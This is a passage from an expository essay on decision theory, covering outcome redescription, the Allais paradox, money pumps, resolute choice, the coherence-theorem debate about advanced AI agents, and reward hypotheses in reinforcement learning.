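But some redescriptions are obviously right. In an example from Amartya Sen, a guest offered two pieces of cake takes the smaller one. When the host adds a third, larger piece, the guest takes the larger of the original two. The guest is being polite by never taking the largest piece, and the choices look inconsistent only if we describe the pieces by size alone, ignoring whether each is the largest on offer. We need a rule that allows this redescription but not the arbitrary ones.

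### Broome's rule

John Broome proposed distinguishing two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is rational to mind having thrown away a sure million, we may count getting nothing after turning down the million as a different outcome from getting nothing when no sure million was on offer. We may not also divide "nothing" by which losing ticket came up if it is not rational to care about that. The axioms then rule out some choices again, because a person must treat outcomes alike when there is no good reason to prefer one.

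One objection to Broome's rule is that it brings in a separate theory of value. Expected utility theory is supposed to tell people how to pursue whatever they want, but the rule requires a judgement about what it is rational to want. Two people who accept all the axioms will disagree about whether the Allais chooser is irrational if one thinks regret over a reasonable gamble is foolish and the other thinks it sensible.

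Baccelli and Mongin point out that "rational" could instead mean only that a preference fits the person's other desires. But then an outsider can excuse almost anything by inventing a suitable desire. James Dreier objected that a guest whose choice could be explained by politeness may have had another reason for it. His rule treats two outcomes as different only if the person actually prefers one to the other. That is easy to check when a guest is choosing cake, but Baccelli and Mongin doubt that people making Allais choices could say whether they distinguish winning nothing after turning down a sure prize from winning nothing when no sure prize was offered. An answer such as "I would have regretted it" does not settle how to divide the outcomes.

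Nobody can apply a consistency requirement without deciding when two outcomes are the same. Samuelson's argument that only one branch of a lottery happens is convincing only if the description of that branch includes everything that matters about it. Wolfgang Schwarz would keep the simple expected-utility rule and constrain the utility function instead. This seems reasonable, but it means independence alone can't show that the Allais choices are irrational.

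### Outcomes that require impossible acts

Describing outcomes more finely also creates a technical problem in Savage's framework, which assumes that an agent can rank every assignment of consequences to states. These assignments include constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. Suppose one consequence is "nothing, although a win was 99% likely". An act with this consequence on every ticket would never pay anything, so a win could not have been likely. Savage's derivation of utilities and probabilities relies on preferences among constant acts, but no real choice could reveal preferences about an impossible one.

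Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) note in *Counterfactual Desirability* that Broome recognised this tension. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has a similar problem because it requires the agent to rank every lottery over the redescribed outcomes. One such lottery gives an even chance of "nothing, although a win was 99% likely" and some other kind of loss, which makes no sense because the lottery offers no chance of a win.

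### Valuing what might have been

Bradley and Stefánsson avoid impossible acts by using Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which an agent assigns probabilities and desirabilities to propositions. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is given that the proposition is true. Bradley and Stefánsson add propositions about what would have happened under other conditions, so the value of an actual result can depend on whether those propositions are true.

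They apply this to a problem that Peter Diamond raised in 1967. Ann and Bob have equal claims to a single kidney, and a hospital prefers tossing a coin to giving the kidney directly to either of them. No utilities for "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it" can represent this preference, because their average cannot exceed both. But suppose that "Bob gets it, and Ann would have got it on tails" has a value of 1, while "Bob gets it, and would have got it anyway" has a value of 0. If the corresponding outcomes for Ann have the same values, the coin toss has an expected value of 1, and giving the kidney directly to either person has a value of 0.

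In the Allais choices, winning nothing is worse when the other option would have guaranteed a prize. Broome would explain these choices by regret and the other case by fairness, whereas Bradley and Stefánsson explain both by saying that the value of an outcome depends on what might have been.

They do not consider this a defence of expected utility. In their framework, expected utility requires that only what actually happens matters, that the value of what would happen under one condition does not depend on what would happen under another, and that actual facts are probabilistically independent of what would have happened otherwise. They find the last requirement implausible. If a prize is in one of two boxes and you open the empty one, you know you would have found the prize in the other.

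The box example is weaker evidence against Savage than they suggest. In his theory, the states would be the two possible locations of the prize, and each location determines what you would find in either box. The argument is evidence against a stronger version of expected utility that must hold however we divide up the possibilities, including by which box you open.

### Is risk a feature of an outcome?

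Regret and disappointment belong to particular results, but Buchak's agents may feel neither. They care about features of the whole gamble, such as how bad the worst result could be. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that her formula cannot explain Diamond's preference, because it never values a lottery above its best prize.

*Buchak on risk and rationality III* nevertheless presents Richard Pettigrew's way of writing Buchak's theory as expected utility. Her formula multiplies each outcome's utility by a weight that depends on the whole gamble. Pettigrew divides this weight by the outcome's probability and multiplies the utility by the result to get a new utility. The expected value of the new utilities equals the value Buchak's formula gives the gamble. Because a single risk function determines all the adjustments, the method still rules out some patterns of choice.

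The three results of lottery B have probabilities of 0.01, 0.89 and 0.10. The earlier agent who squares probabilities gives them weights of 0.0199, 0.9701 and 0.01. Pettigrew multiplies each result's utility by its weight divided by its probability, which is 1.99, 1.09 and 0.1 respectively. The table starts from three sets of utilities that differ only by an added constant and so represent the same preferences.

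| Original utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million | New utility of nothing from B | $1 million from B | $5 million from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 1.09 | 0.2 |
| 10, 11, 12 | 19.9 | 11.99 | 1.2 |
| −2, −1, 0 | −3.98 | −1.09 | 0 |

In the top row, five million from B is worse than one million from B. Winning nothing is best in the middle row and worst in the bottom row. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak accepts that Pettigrew's construction is consistent, but uses examples like this to argue that the new utilities mix two attitudes and do not measure how good anything is.

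Buchak's book had already objected that utility should attach to ends alone, not to ends combined with means. Pettigrew answered that people can reasonably care how an outcome comes about. For example, you might value a death as worse if you caused it. But in that example you can say which death is worse, whereas the order of the new utilities changes with an arbitrary constant. Buchak is right that the new utilities explain nothing further, since both versions permit the same choices.

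Describing outcomes more fully can also cause problems for Buchak's theory. A sure million is itself a gamble over how the rest of a life will go, so it guarantees less than it seems to. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, argue that her theory cannot easily produce the Allais choices once outcomes are fully described, and they reject two replies she has offered.

### Utility over what would have happened

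Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, develop the idea that missed results matter more systematically. Their utility function depends on the decision taken and on what every available decision would have produced. They prove that the expected value of such a function represents preferences over lotteries of these more detailed outcomes exactly when those preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The proof applies the original theorem to these outcomes.

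Such utilities can represent a concern about causing harm. Suppose 6/7 of defendants would avoid rearrest if a judge imposed cash bail, compared with 5/6 if the judge released them. If a defendant's outcome under bail is independent of their outcome under release, bail prevents a rearrest in about 14% of cases and causes one in about 12%. A judge who gives a rearrest caused by bail twice the weight of one prevented by bail would release defendants, even though slightly more of them would be rearrested.

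Koch and colleagues treat the common ratio version of Allais's problem in the same way. They use a formula from Bell in which the value of receiving *y* when the other option would have paid *z* is

*y* + 1 − exp(−λ(*y* − *z*)).

Large missed gains therefore count very heavily. In the choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, someone who gambles and loses always misses 3,000. When the chances are 25% and 20%, Koch and colleagues assume separate draws, which gives four cases:

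| Result of the two draws | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both options win | 0.05 |
| Only the 4,000 wins | 0.15 |
| Only the 3,000 wins | 0.20 |
| Neither wins | 0.60 |

With λ = 0.003, the sure 3,000 scores about 2,985 and the 80% chance of 4,000 scores 1,580. The 20% chance of 4,000 scores −820 and the 25% chance of 3,000 scores −23,664. The agent therefore makes the usual choices, taking the sure 3,000 in the first pair and the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second. Independence still holds because the cases added when the chances are reduced include which option the agent chose and what it missed, so the two options are no longer mixed with the same third lottery.

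With these numbers, however, the agent would rather have no choice than choose between two free chances to win money, because getting nothing when nothing was on offer scores 0. Setting λ to 0.0024 removes this odd preference but keeps the usual choices.

As with regret theory, the result depends on separate draws for the two gambles. If the 4,000 gamble can win only when the 3,000 gamble does, the agent must choose the 3,000 gamble again.

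Independence and transitivity may still fail if we look only at the money received. Koch and colleagues give an example with three lotteries, each of which pays one of three equally likely amounts: 2, 4 or 9; 1, 6 or 8; and 3, 5 or 7. If the lotteries are drawn separately and an agent wants only to beat the alternative, it prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, with a 5/9 chance of winning each time. Its preferences over the larger set of outcomes contain no cycle, because that set treats choosing a lottery over one rival as different from choosing it over another, but the agent still makes the same cyclic choices.

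### Levi's incomplete preferences

Isaac Levi gave up completeness instead of redescribing the outcomes. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, explains that Levi's theory allows both utilities and probabilities to be indeterminate, so an agent can be unable to compare two options, and both can then be permissible.

Suppose u(0) = 0 and u(5) = 1, but the agent can only narrow u(1) to a value between 0.85 and 0.95. At 0.95, A is better than B and C is better than D, while at 0.85 both comparisons reverse. All four options are therefore permissible, and choosing A and D does not reveal two preferences that together violate independence.

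This permits the Allais choices but doesn't explain why they are common, because B and C are just as permissible. It could help to add a rule that the agent takes the option with the better worst result whenever its utilities disagree. The agent then chooses A over B, but it may choose either C or D because both can pay nothing. Helzner notes that pairwise choices alone do not show whether a person has violated independence or lacks a complete ranking.

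### Whole histories as outcomes of policies

For policies, we can likewise describe outcomes more finely by defining utility over trajectories. Each outcome then includes everything that happened on the way to the final result, so preferences that seem to violate independence over final results may satisfy it over trajectories.

But a trajectory records what happened, not how likely it was. Suppose a machine can give the kidney to Ann or to Bob. If Bob gets it, the trajectory is the same whether the machine's policy gave Ann an even chance or no chance. So no utility function over trajectories can give the even policy a higher expected utility than both of the certain ones. If the machine can also choose to toss a coin, the trajectory records the toss and a utility function can reward it. Expected utility can therefore represent a preference for fair procedures if they are events in the world,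 but not if they consist only of the policy's own probabilities.

Recording what would have happened otherwise does not remove this limit. Koch and colleagues examine a proposal by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil to calculate each treatment's chance of survival before applying the utility function. Suppose choosing a new treatment scores ½ if its chance of survival is higher than the old one's, and 0 otherwise. It scores ½ in a population where only the new treatment works, and 0 in a second population where only the old treatment works. In a mixture of 40% of either population and 60% of the second, the new treatment's chance of survival is at most 40% and the old one's is at least 60%, so choosing the new treatment scores 0. The first population was preferred before mixing, but the two mixtures tie, which violates independence even with counterfactual results included.

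If we instead included the policy's probabilities in the description of every trajectory, policies with different probabilities would share no outcomes, and expected utility could represent almost any ranking of them, including the one with a threshold at one half.

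## Whether violating independence leads to self-defeating choices over time

If people aren't allowed to redescribe outcomes at will, some of their preferences violate independence. Savage and Samuelson objected to such preferences by considering each branch of a lottery separately. A stronger objection is that people who act on these preferences in a series of choices can end up worse off by their own standards, for instance by paying for something they could have kept for free.

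### The first Allais choice in two stages

In 1968 Raiffa recast Allais's problem as a sequence. A draw gives you $1 million with probability 0.89. If it doesn't, you then choose between $1 million and the earlier lottery L, which gives $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. Planning to take the million amounts to choosing Allais's lottery A. Planning to take L amounts to choosing lottery B, which gives $5 million with probability 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10, $1 million with probability 0.89, and nothing with probability 0.01.

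The agent described earlier, which squares probabilities and assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to the three prizes, values A at 1 and B at 0.9901, so it plans to take the million. But at the choice point it values L at (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65 and the million at only 1, so it takes L. It abandons its plan without learning anything unexpected, since it knew before the draw that it might reach this point and what its options would be.

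If the agent foresees this, it will pay to bind itself. It gets A with a binding commitment and B without one, so it would give up as much as 0.0099 of utility in every outcome to have the commitment. If its utility is linear between $0 and $1 million, it would pay up to $9,900 to prevent its own unforced choice.

The agent will also refuse free information. Suppose it has to choose between A and B, but can first find out whether the draw fell in the 89%. If it doesn't look, it takes A, worth 1. If it looks, it will choose L whenever the choice matters, which gives it B. It would refuse to look even for a bonus worth 0.005 in every outcome, because looking would then be worth only 0.9951. An expected-utility maximiser never has this problem, because whatever it learns, it chooses what it would have planned for that case, so free information at worst makes no difference.

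Everyone who makes the Allais choices faces this problem in one of the two trees. In the second Allais choice, the 89% chance pays nothing, and the choice point is the same as before. Someone who prefers A to B and D to C plans to take the million in the first tree and L in the second. If they judge the choice point only by the options it offers, they will choose the same option in both trees and so abandon one of these plans. The agent that squares probabilities abandons its plan to take the million in the first tree. The agent with the score (*p*₃ + 2)/(*p*₁ + 0.1) takes the million in both trees, because it scores the million at 20 and L at only about 15.2.

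### Hammond's argument

The philosopher Arthur Burks turned this kind of conflict into a general argument for expected utility in 1977, but economists did not notice. It became well known through Hammond's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), which models decisions as trees whose branch points can be choices, chance events with known probabilities, or uncertain states of the world. In terms of preferences, the part that concerns independence needs three assumptions:

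1. *Separability.* At a choice point, the agent considers only what is still possible. If it can choose A or B there, it chooses A exactly when it ranks A at least as high as B, whatever might have happened on other branches. Economists call this consequentialism, though it is not the ethical theory of that name.
2. *Dynamic consistency.* The agent carries out the plan it preferred at the start.
3. *Irrelevance of the tree.* A plan is only as good as the lottery it produces, however the tree arranges the choices and draws.

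In a tree that leads to a choice between A and B with probability *p* and to C otherwise, separability implies that the agent chooses A at the choice point if and only if A ≽ B. Dynamic consistency implies that it does so if and only if it earlier ranked the plan of taking A at least as high as the plan of taking B. By the third assumption, those plans are the mixtures *p*A + (1 − *p*)C and *p*B + (1 − *p*)C. So the agent ranks the mixtures as it ranks A and B, which is independence.

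Hammond began with behaviour rather than preferences, and relied mainly on the third assumption. McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) quotes his conclusion that "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant" to the consequences of acceptable behaviour. This assumption is substantive because it already requires an agent that prefers A to B in a single choice to find some way of getting A in every tree that offers it. Cubitt's *Rational Dynamic Choice and Expected Utility Theory* (1996) separates the requirements on dynamic choice that support independence from those that support a consistent ranking, so someone could accept the case for the ranking and still resist the case for independence.

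An agent that violates independence has to give up at least one of the three assumptions. Which it gives up depends on how it chooses in a decision tree.

| Way of choosing | What the agent does in the first tree | Value at the start | Assumption it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to take the million, then takes L | Expects 1, gets 0.9901 | Dynamic consistency |
| Foresighted | Predicts that it will take L, and pays to prevent this if it can | 0.9901, or 1 less the payment | Irrelevance of the tree |
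| Resolute | Plans to take the million and does so | 1 | Separability |

Hardly anyone defends naive choice. A *myopic* agent, which treats each choice as the only one it will ever make, does no better than a naive one because it also takes L at the choice point.

### Money pumps

A dealer who knows the agent's preferences can profit from its inconsistency. Suppose the agent that squares probabilities owns B. Before the draw, the dealer offers to replace B with A for $5,000, and the agent accepts because 0.995 is more than 0.9901. If the draw leads to the choice point, the dealer offers to replace the million with L for another $5,000, and the agent accepts again. The agent always ends up with what B would have given it, minus $5,000 or $10,000.

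A foresighted agent anticipates the second trade and refuses the first, so this scheme works only against myopic and naive agents. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses a different scheme against agents with foresight. The agent begins with A, a sure million. The dealer will offer L in exchange for the million if the choice point arrives, but will leave now for $5,000. The agent knows that it would accept L, so it is choosing between B, worth 0.9901, and a sure million less $5,000, worth 0.995, and it pays the dealer to leave. If it had refused every offer, it would have kept the whole million.

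Another of Gustafsson's schemes exploits a person who makes Allais's choices, without relying on what the person prefers at the choice point. A fair coin decides whether you own B or C. The dealer will then offer, for $2, to replace B with A or C with D. You prefer A to B and D to C, so you accept whichever offer you get. Before the toss, you therefore face an even chance of A or D, less $2. An even chance of A or D is the same lottery as an even chance of B or C, since both give $5 million with probability 0.05, $1 million with probability 0.50 and nothing with probability 0.45. The trades therefore cost you $2 and gain you nothing. If the dealer offers before the toss to forgo the trades for $1, you should accept, although you could have had the same lottery for free by refusing every offer.

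The scheme also works against Ellsberg's choices. If you flip a coin to choose between betting on black and betting on "red or yellow", you have a one-half chance of winning whichever ball is drawn. The same is true if you flip it to choose between red and "black or yellow", the bets most people prefer, so paying to switch from the first pair to the second gains nothing.

Foresight here means reasoning backwards from the last choice. This is controversial when the agent must trust its own rationality even after choosing irrationally. In these schemes the agent pays at the first choice, and paying ends the sequence, so the argument doesn't need that assumption. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Gustafsson had designed such an upfront money pump against cyclic preferences in 2020.

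In 1988, Teddy Seidenfeld had found a different fault in foresighted violators of independence: replacing a later option with one they consider equally good can change their earlier choice. At the choice point, the agent that squares probabilities values L at 1.65, so it is indifferent between L and a sure sum with that utility. If the sure sum replaces L, the plan of taking it is worth 1 + 0.11² × 0.65 ≈ 1.008 before the draw, more than a sure million. With L itself, the plan is worth 0.9901, less than a sure million. The replacement therefore reverses the agent's earlier choice between the plan and the million. Seidenfeld concluded that it is safer to give up a complete ranking, as Levi does, than to give up independence.

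Some violations of independence are harder to exploit with a money pump. The simplest pumps need a strict reversal, in which the agent prefers A to B but prefers the mixture containing B to the same mixture with A in its place. An agent that prefers A to B but is indifferent between the mixtures also violates the axiom, but Gustafsson has to assume completeness, transitivity and respect for stochastic dominance to turn its preferences into a reversal. Violations of continuity are even harder to exploit. The courier who puts safety first would pay a fixed sum to remove even a tiny risk of drowning. A dealer can therefore collect that sum for almost nothing in return, which Gustafsson admits is only nearly a money pump.

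### Past risks and resolute choice

Mark Machina rejected separability in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). On his view, an agent that violates independence should still take into account, at the choice point, the 89% chance of something else that it has already borne. In the first tree, it should therefore rank the million and L as it ranked A and B at the start, and take the million. In the second tree, it should rank them as it ranked C and D, and take L. It always does what it prefers at the time, and its choices agree with its plans.

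The hospital with one kidney makes Machina's view attractive. Suppose the coin gives the kidney to Ann. Bob could point out that the hospital prefers tossing a coin to giving Ann the kidney directly, and ask for another toss. The hospital can reply that Bob has had his chance. The past toss matters because it made the procedure fair. It is less clear why having missed an 89% chance of a million should make someone more cautious with the next million. If the reason is disappointment, we can include that disappointment in the outcomes. Machina's view also needs a limit on which past risks count, since an adult deciding whether to buy a bond presumably shouldn't have to consider the risks of a childhood illness.

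McClennen's *resolute* agent evaluates all the plans at the start, adopts the best one and carries it out. Since it keeps the million at the choice point, it has no reason to pay the dealer or refuse information. *On The Independence Axiom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends this as what people ordinarily do when they keep a commitment that has become burdensome. The post also stresses that Hammond's assumptions are sufficient for independence but stronger than needed to avoid money pumps, since the dealer cannot exploit an agent that always carries out its plan.

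*Money-Pump Arguments* considers four things resoluteness could be. If the agent at the choice point still prefers L, all things considered, it keeps the million against its own preference. If adopting the plan changes its preferences, it escapes only by giving up the preferences it was supposed to defend. If adopting the plan makes it unable to choose L, it has bound itself in a way that the original tree did not include, and the dealer could charge for that too. Finally, the agent might care about keeping to its plan for its own sake, but Gustafsson sees no reason to care about a past decision once the reasons for it no longer apply.

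These objections are convincing against an agent that wants L more at the choice point. They are weaker against one whose only preferences are about whole plans, because it has no separate preference for L to override. The LessWrong post makes this reply to Gustafsson. One commenter objects that dropping separability then makes little sense as a defence against money pumps. The commenter argues that money pumps are bad because the agent gets less of what it wants than it could have had, and that the same happens to an agent that turns down the better of two available options for the sake of a branch that can no longer happen. This objection assumes that "better" at the choice point means better from there onwards, which the resolute agent denies.

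In a 2022 comment that the post quotes, the decision theorist Scott Garrabrant says that every argument for utility he knows of assumes or implies that after an observation you stop caring about the worlds where it went differently. *Updateless* decision theories drop this assumption and have the agent choose a single policy for all possible observations in advance. Such an agent has no later preferences that could conflict with its policy, so money pumps give it no reason to satisfy independence. It may still rank policies by expected utility, but that would need a different justification.

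Benja Fallenstein offered such a case in 2012, arguing that if one result of an experiment would make a plan look more attractive, and the other would make it look no less attractive, you should already find it more attractive. This is plausible, but it assumes that how a plan would look after each result determines how good it is now. Someone who rejects separability has no reason to accept that.

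The post's example of a successful resolute agent is less persuasive. The agent maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth, using different formulas for bets that multiply wealth and bets that add to it. Commenters reply that, for bets that multiply wealth, maximising the growth rate is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, which satisfies independence. Such an agent sticks to its plan because it never wants to change it. The post would need a case where the agent is tempted to change its plan and does better by keeping to it.

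### Buchak and her critics

Buchak's theory uses the rank-dependent formula, so it also covers the agent that squares probabilities. She agrees that it is irrational to choose an option when another available option is better whatever happens. But she argues that neither foresighted nor resolute agents do this, because the resolute agent gets the better option and the foresighted agent never has it available.

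The philosopher R. A. Briggs disputes the claim about foresighted agents, using the case where free information comes with a bonus. The agent refuses the offer and ends up with A, but it could have accepted, chosen A anyway, and received A plus the bonus. Briggs argues that this option was available because the agent could have performed each step.

Buchak answers that it depends on what an agent is, but that on neither view does the agent have the better option and fail to take it. If we see a person as a series of momentary selves, each self can influence later ones only as it might influence other people. The self that decides whether to look cannot make the later choice, so "look, and then choose A" is never an option. If we see the person as a single agent extended over time, that agent can choose whole courses of action. It then has no reason to treat its own later choices as fixed,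 so it should be resolute.

On the first view, the refusal resembles a game in which two players each make their best move and reach a result that both like less than another. Most game theorists call this unfortunate, not irrational, and Buchak says the same about the momentary selves. But the comparison is only partly reassuring, because players usually get into this trouble by wanting different things, whereas the agent's two selves have the same utilities and attitude to risk and differ only in what they know. Gustafsson makes a similar point about money pumps: the first payment may be sensible given the agent's preferences, but those preferences prevent the agent from keeping what it has. Buchak can still insist that no single choice was a mistake. Whether that is enough depends on how much unity over time we expect of a rational person.

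Richard Pettigrew criticises Buchak without appealing to sequences of choices. Suppose that a bet on heads pays 100 units of utility if a fair coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, a bet on tails does the opposite, and not betting gives 50. Expected utility values each option at 50. Buchak's agent values each bet at 25 and not betting at 50. However the coin lands, the squared differences between these values and the actual payoffs add up to 5,000 for expected utility and 6,250 for Buchak's agent. This shows only that Buchak's numbers are worse estimates of the payoffs and not, as Buchak points out, that her agent chooses an option that is worse in every case. An agent that cares about guarantees need not treat the value of a gamble as a forecast of what it will pay.

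### When every choice includes the risks of a whole life

An expected-utility maximiser can simplify a decision by replacing any part of a gamble with its expected utility, but Buchak's agent can't. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) gives an example of a gamble with three equally likely outcomes, whose utilities are 0, 1 and 2. With squared probabilities, the gamble is worth 5/9. The two worse outcomes are worth 1/4 as a separate gamble, but if we replace both of them with a sure 1/4, the whole gamble is worth only 4/9.

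Briggs objects that this makes ordinary decisions much harder. Buchak replies that the agent can still divide a gamble into blocks of outcomes that are adjacent in its ranking and calculate each block's contribution separately. This helps with a purchase, for example, if every outcome with a faulty product is worse than every outcome with a working one, but not when good and bad outcomes are spread across the possibilities.

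Because grouping outcomes changes the answer, Buchak says the theory applies to final outcomes, which include everything the agent cares about. Even a "sure" million is then a gamble, because the rest of the agent's life is uncertain. Thoma and Weisberg represent this uncertainty by adding a normally distributed amount of utility, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, to every prize. Winning the million adds 1, so the added risk is modest. The agent that squares probabilities now values A at about 0.887 and B at about 0.900. It still prefers D to C, so it takes the riskier option both times and no longer makes the Allais choices.

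Thoma and Weisberg tried to restore the pattern by replacing the square with other powers between 1 and 10. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the agent started to prefer C to D before it started to prefer A to B. With a standard deviation of 0.1, powers from 2.05 to almost 2.9 worked, but someone with so little risk in their life would have to be almost certain that life without the million will turn out worse than they would normally expect with it. With 0.19, only some powers between 2.5 and 2.6 worked. Even squaring is rather extreme, because an agent with linear utility would then take an even bet only if the possible gain were at least three times the possible loss.

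A defender of Buchak's theory can say that people may decide for themselves how far into the future to describe an outcome, and that most of them stop at winning the million. People probably do think about the Allais choices this way. But this defence is awkward for Buchak, because what a person should choose under the theory then depends on where they happen to stop.

Repeated bets raise a similar problem. Suppose an agent with linear utility squares probabilities and is offered a bet with an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200. It values one bet at −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25, so it refuses. It values two independent bets taken together at −$12.50, three at about $9, and a hundred at about $4,150, compared with an average profit of $5,000 for the hundred. If the agent evaluates its life as a whole and expects many such bets, it should accept nearly all the favourable ones.

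In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) argues that Buchak's theory makes approximately the same recommendations as expected utility theory under common assumptions about dynamic choice and the framing of decisions. Relaxing these assumptions creates another problem, because the theory then no longer describes a steady attitude to risk. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2009 that agents who violate independence should generally behave like expected-utility maximisers if they face many lotteries. His argument requires the lotteries to be independent and limited in size, and their results to add up. It has little bearing on the choice of a career or the risk of a worldwide recession, where one result can outweigh thousands of small bets and caution seems most reasonable.

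### The dispute over coherence theorems

Researchers who worry about advanced AI have often used money pumps to predict what capable agents will be like. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is a standard statement of the argument. It gives the example of a hospital that spends more to save a life with one treatment than with another, and so could save more lives with the same money. Yudkowsky argues that agents that avoid such waste will look to us as if they have consistent probabilities and utilities. If so, a sufficiently capable agent should look like an expected-utility maximiser.

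Elliott Thornley replied in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem says what this argument requires, namely that an agent which cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a strategy that some other available strategy dominates. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem mentions neither strategies nor losses. Results that do concern sequences of choices need further assumptions:

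| Result | What it assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | The four axioms | Expected utility represents the preferences |
| Hammond's argument | Separability, dynamic consistency, irrelevance of the tree | Independence |
| Pump against strict reversals | Foresight, separability, and paying a little for anything one strictly prefers | The agent pays for what it could have kept |
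| Pump against all violations of independence | The same, with completeness, transitivity and respect for dominance | The agent pays for what it could have kept |

Gustafsson's argument that a money pump shows preferences to be irrational also assumes that a loss in one possible situation counts against them in every situation. This assumption may be reasonable as a standard for rational preferences, but it is much less useful for predicting how an AI system will behave, since the system may never meet a dealer who knows its preferences and offers the right trades in the right order.

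Thornley's main target was completeness. The courier who can't compare a sure sale with a 0.6 chance of delivery may also be unable to compare that gamble with a sale for $1 less. The courier could then lose a dollar by trading the sale for the gamble and the gamble for the cheaper sale, although neither trade goes against their preferences. But they can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. This rule violates separability because it takes account of the past, but it never requires the courier to choose against a preference. Gustafsson therefore accepts that the main objection to resolute choice does not apply to the rule, and argues instead that breaking it isn't irrational. That is a weak reply to someone who only wants to show that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid losing money.

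In the comments on *On The Independence Axiom*, Thornley objected to its claim that foresight protects violators of independence from money pumps. An agent is usually said to be money-pumped if it pays for something it could have kept for free, and foresighted agents who violate independence do this. The post's author accepted the correction and now relies on resolute choice alone. Thornley also cited Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice.

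Some of Thornley's critics thought the title was wrong. Yudkowsky calls any result a coherence theorem if it shows that agents which avoid some kind of self-inflicted loss are consistent in some way, and there are many such results. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) presents one for an agent whose actions have deterministic results and who values states at some final time. Because that theorem doesn't involve lotteries, it has no bearing on whether we should satisfy independence. The disagreement is partly about what "coherence theorem" means, but Thornley is right that nobody has proved that avoiding dominated strategies alone forces an agent to maximise expected utility, and this is the point that matters for predictions.

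Rohin Shah had argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that even if a capable agent must maximise expected utility, we can infer very little about its behaviour from this if the utility can depend on whole histories. Any stationary deterministic policy maximises expected utility if we assign a utility of 1 to histories that follow it throughout and 0 to all others, just as a suitable reward can make any such policy optimal. A robot that only twitches is an expected-utility maximiser in this sense, and we have no reason to expect it to seek money or resist being switched off.

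Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied to Shah that the arguments still give agents a push toward goal-directed behavior. An agent that notices it is losing something it wants through inconsistent choices has a reason to make them more consistent. This is plausible for an agent that already wants things it can lose, such as money or time. The twitching robot loses nothing it wants, so it has no such reason to change.

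## What must be added to turn a utility over histories into a reward

Even the twitching robot maximises expected utility when utility is defined over whole histories. A reward is more restrictive because it normally depends only on the latest step. If an agent satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms over lotteries of histories, every history has a utility, but the agent's preferences must meet some further condition before such a reward can represent them.

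### A reward that needs the whole past

If the reward may depend on the past, no further condition is necessary. Let *u*(*h*) be the utility of a finite history *h*, and set the utility of the empty history to 0. Whenever a step *t* follows *h*, pay the agent the resulting change in utility:

*u*(*h* followed by *t*) − *u*(*h*).

The rewards for a history add up to its utility, so maximising the expected total reward is the same as maximising expected utility. Bowling and colleagues call this solution trivial, because an agent or designer with limited memory may be unable to calculate the rewards. If there are ten options at each step, there are ten billion ten-step histories, and each may need its own final reward.

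Some preferences need much less memory. The earlier preference for alternating actions, for example, requires remembering only the previous action. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives a general method that merges histories if they end in the same state and leave the agent with the same preferences about what to do next. The merged groups become the states of a new process, in which the past no longer matters. But there can be infinitely many groups even if the original process has only a few states.

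### The reward hypothesis in precise terms

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The word "received" would mean little if the signal could depend on a past that the agent has forgotten. Bowling and colleagues therefore give each part of the hypothesis a definition:

- A goal is a preference ordering over lotteries of finite histories, where a history lists the agent's observations and actions.
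- One policy is at least as good as another if, from some number of steps onwards, the lottery over histories it produces is always at least as good.
- The reward for a step depends only on the latest observation and action. So does the discount that the step applies to everything after it.

The hypothesis then claims that, for every goal, some reward and discount rank all policies in the same way as the goal does.

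The definition for policies leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose rewards are not discounted, and one policy receives 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, while another receives ½ once and then 0 forever. The first policy's total alternates between 1 and 0, while the second's stays at ½, so neither total remains above the other. The two policies are incomparable, even though the agent can compare any two lotteries over finite histories.

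### Discounts that depend on the state and action

Pitis asked whether rational preferences must have the same discount factor at every step, as reinforcement learning usually assumes. In one example, an agent walks forever along a cliff on a low, middle or high path. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up, and Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes that include jumps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the only rewards that fit the optimal policy give the low path a value of −30 and the middle path −20, even though the low path has the higher utility. The same reversal occurs with every other fixed discount factor below 1.

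Pitis's axioms rank *prospects*, each of which consists of a current state and a policy to follow from there. A bare trajectory would be harder to judge, because one that risked entering a dangerous region without doing so doesn't show how the agent would have behaved there. Pitis assumes that preferences over prospects do not depend on the time or on what happened earlier, and adds three axioms to the usual four:

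1. Two policies that would produce the same behaviour from a state are equally good there.
2. The agent ranks plans for what to do after an action in the same way just before taking the action and just after, when it does not yet know which state will result. This is a form of dynamic consistency.
3. Following a policy for *n* steps and then switching to another has a utility that approaches that of never switching as *n* grows.

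These axioms imply that the utility of taking action *a* in state *s* and then following policy Π is

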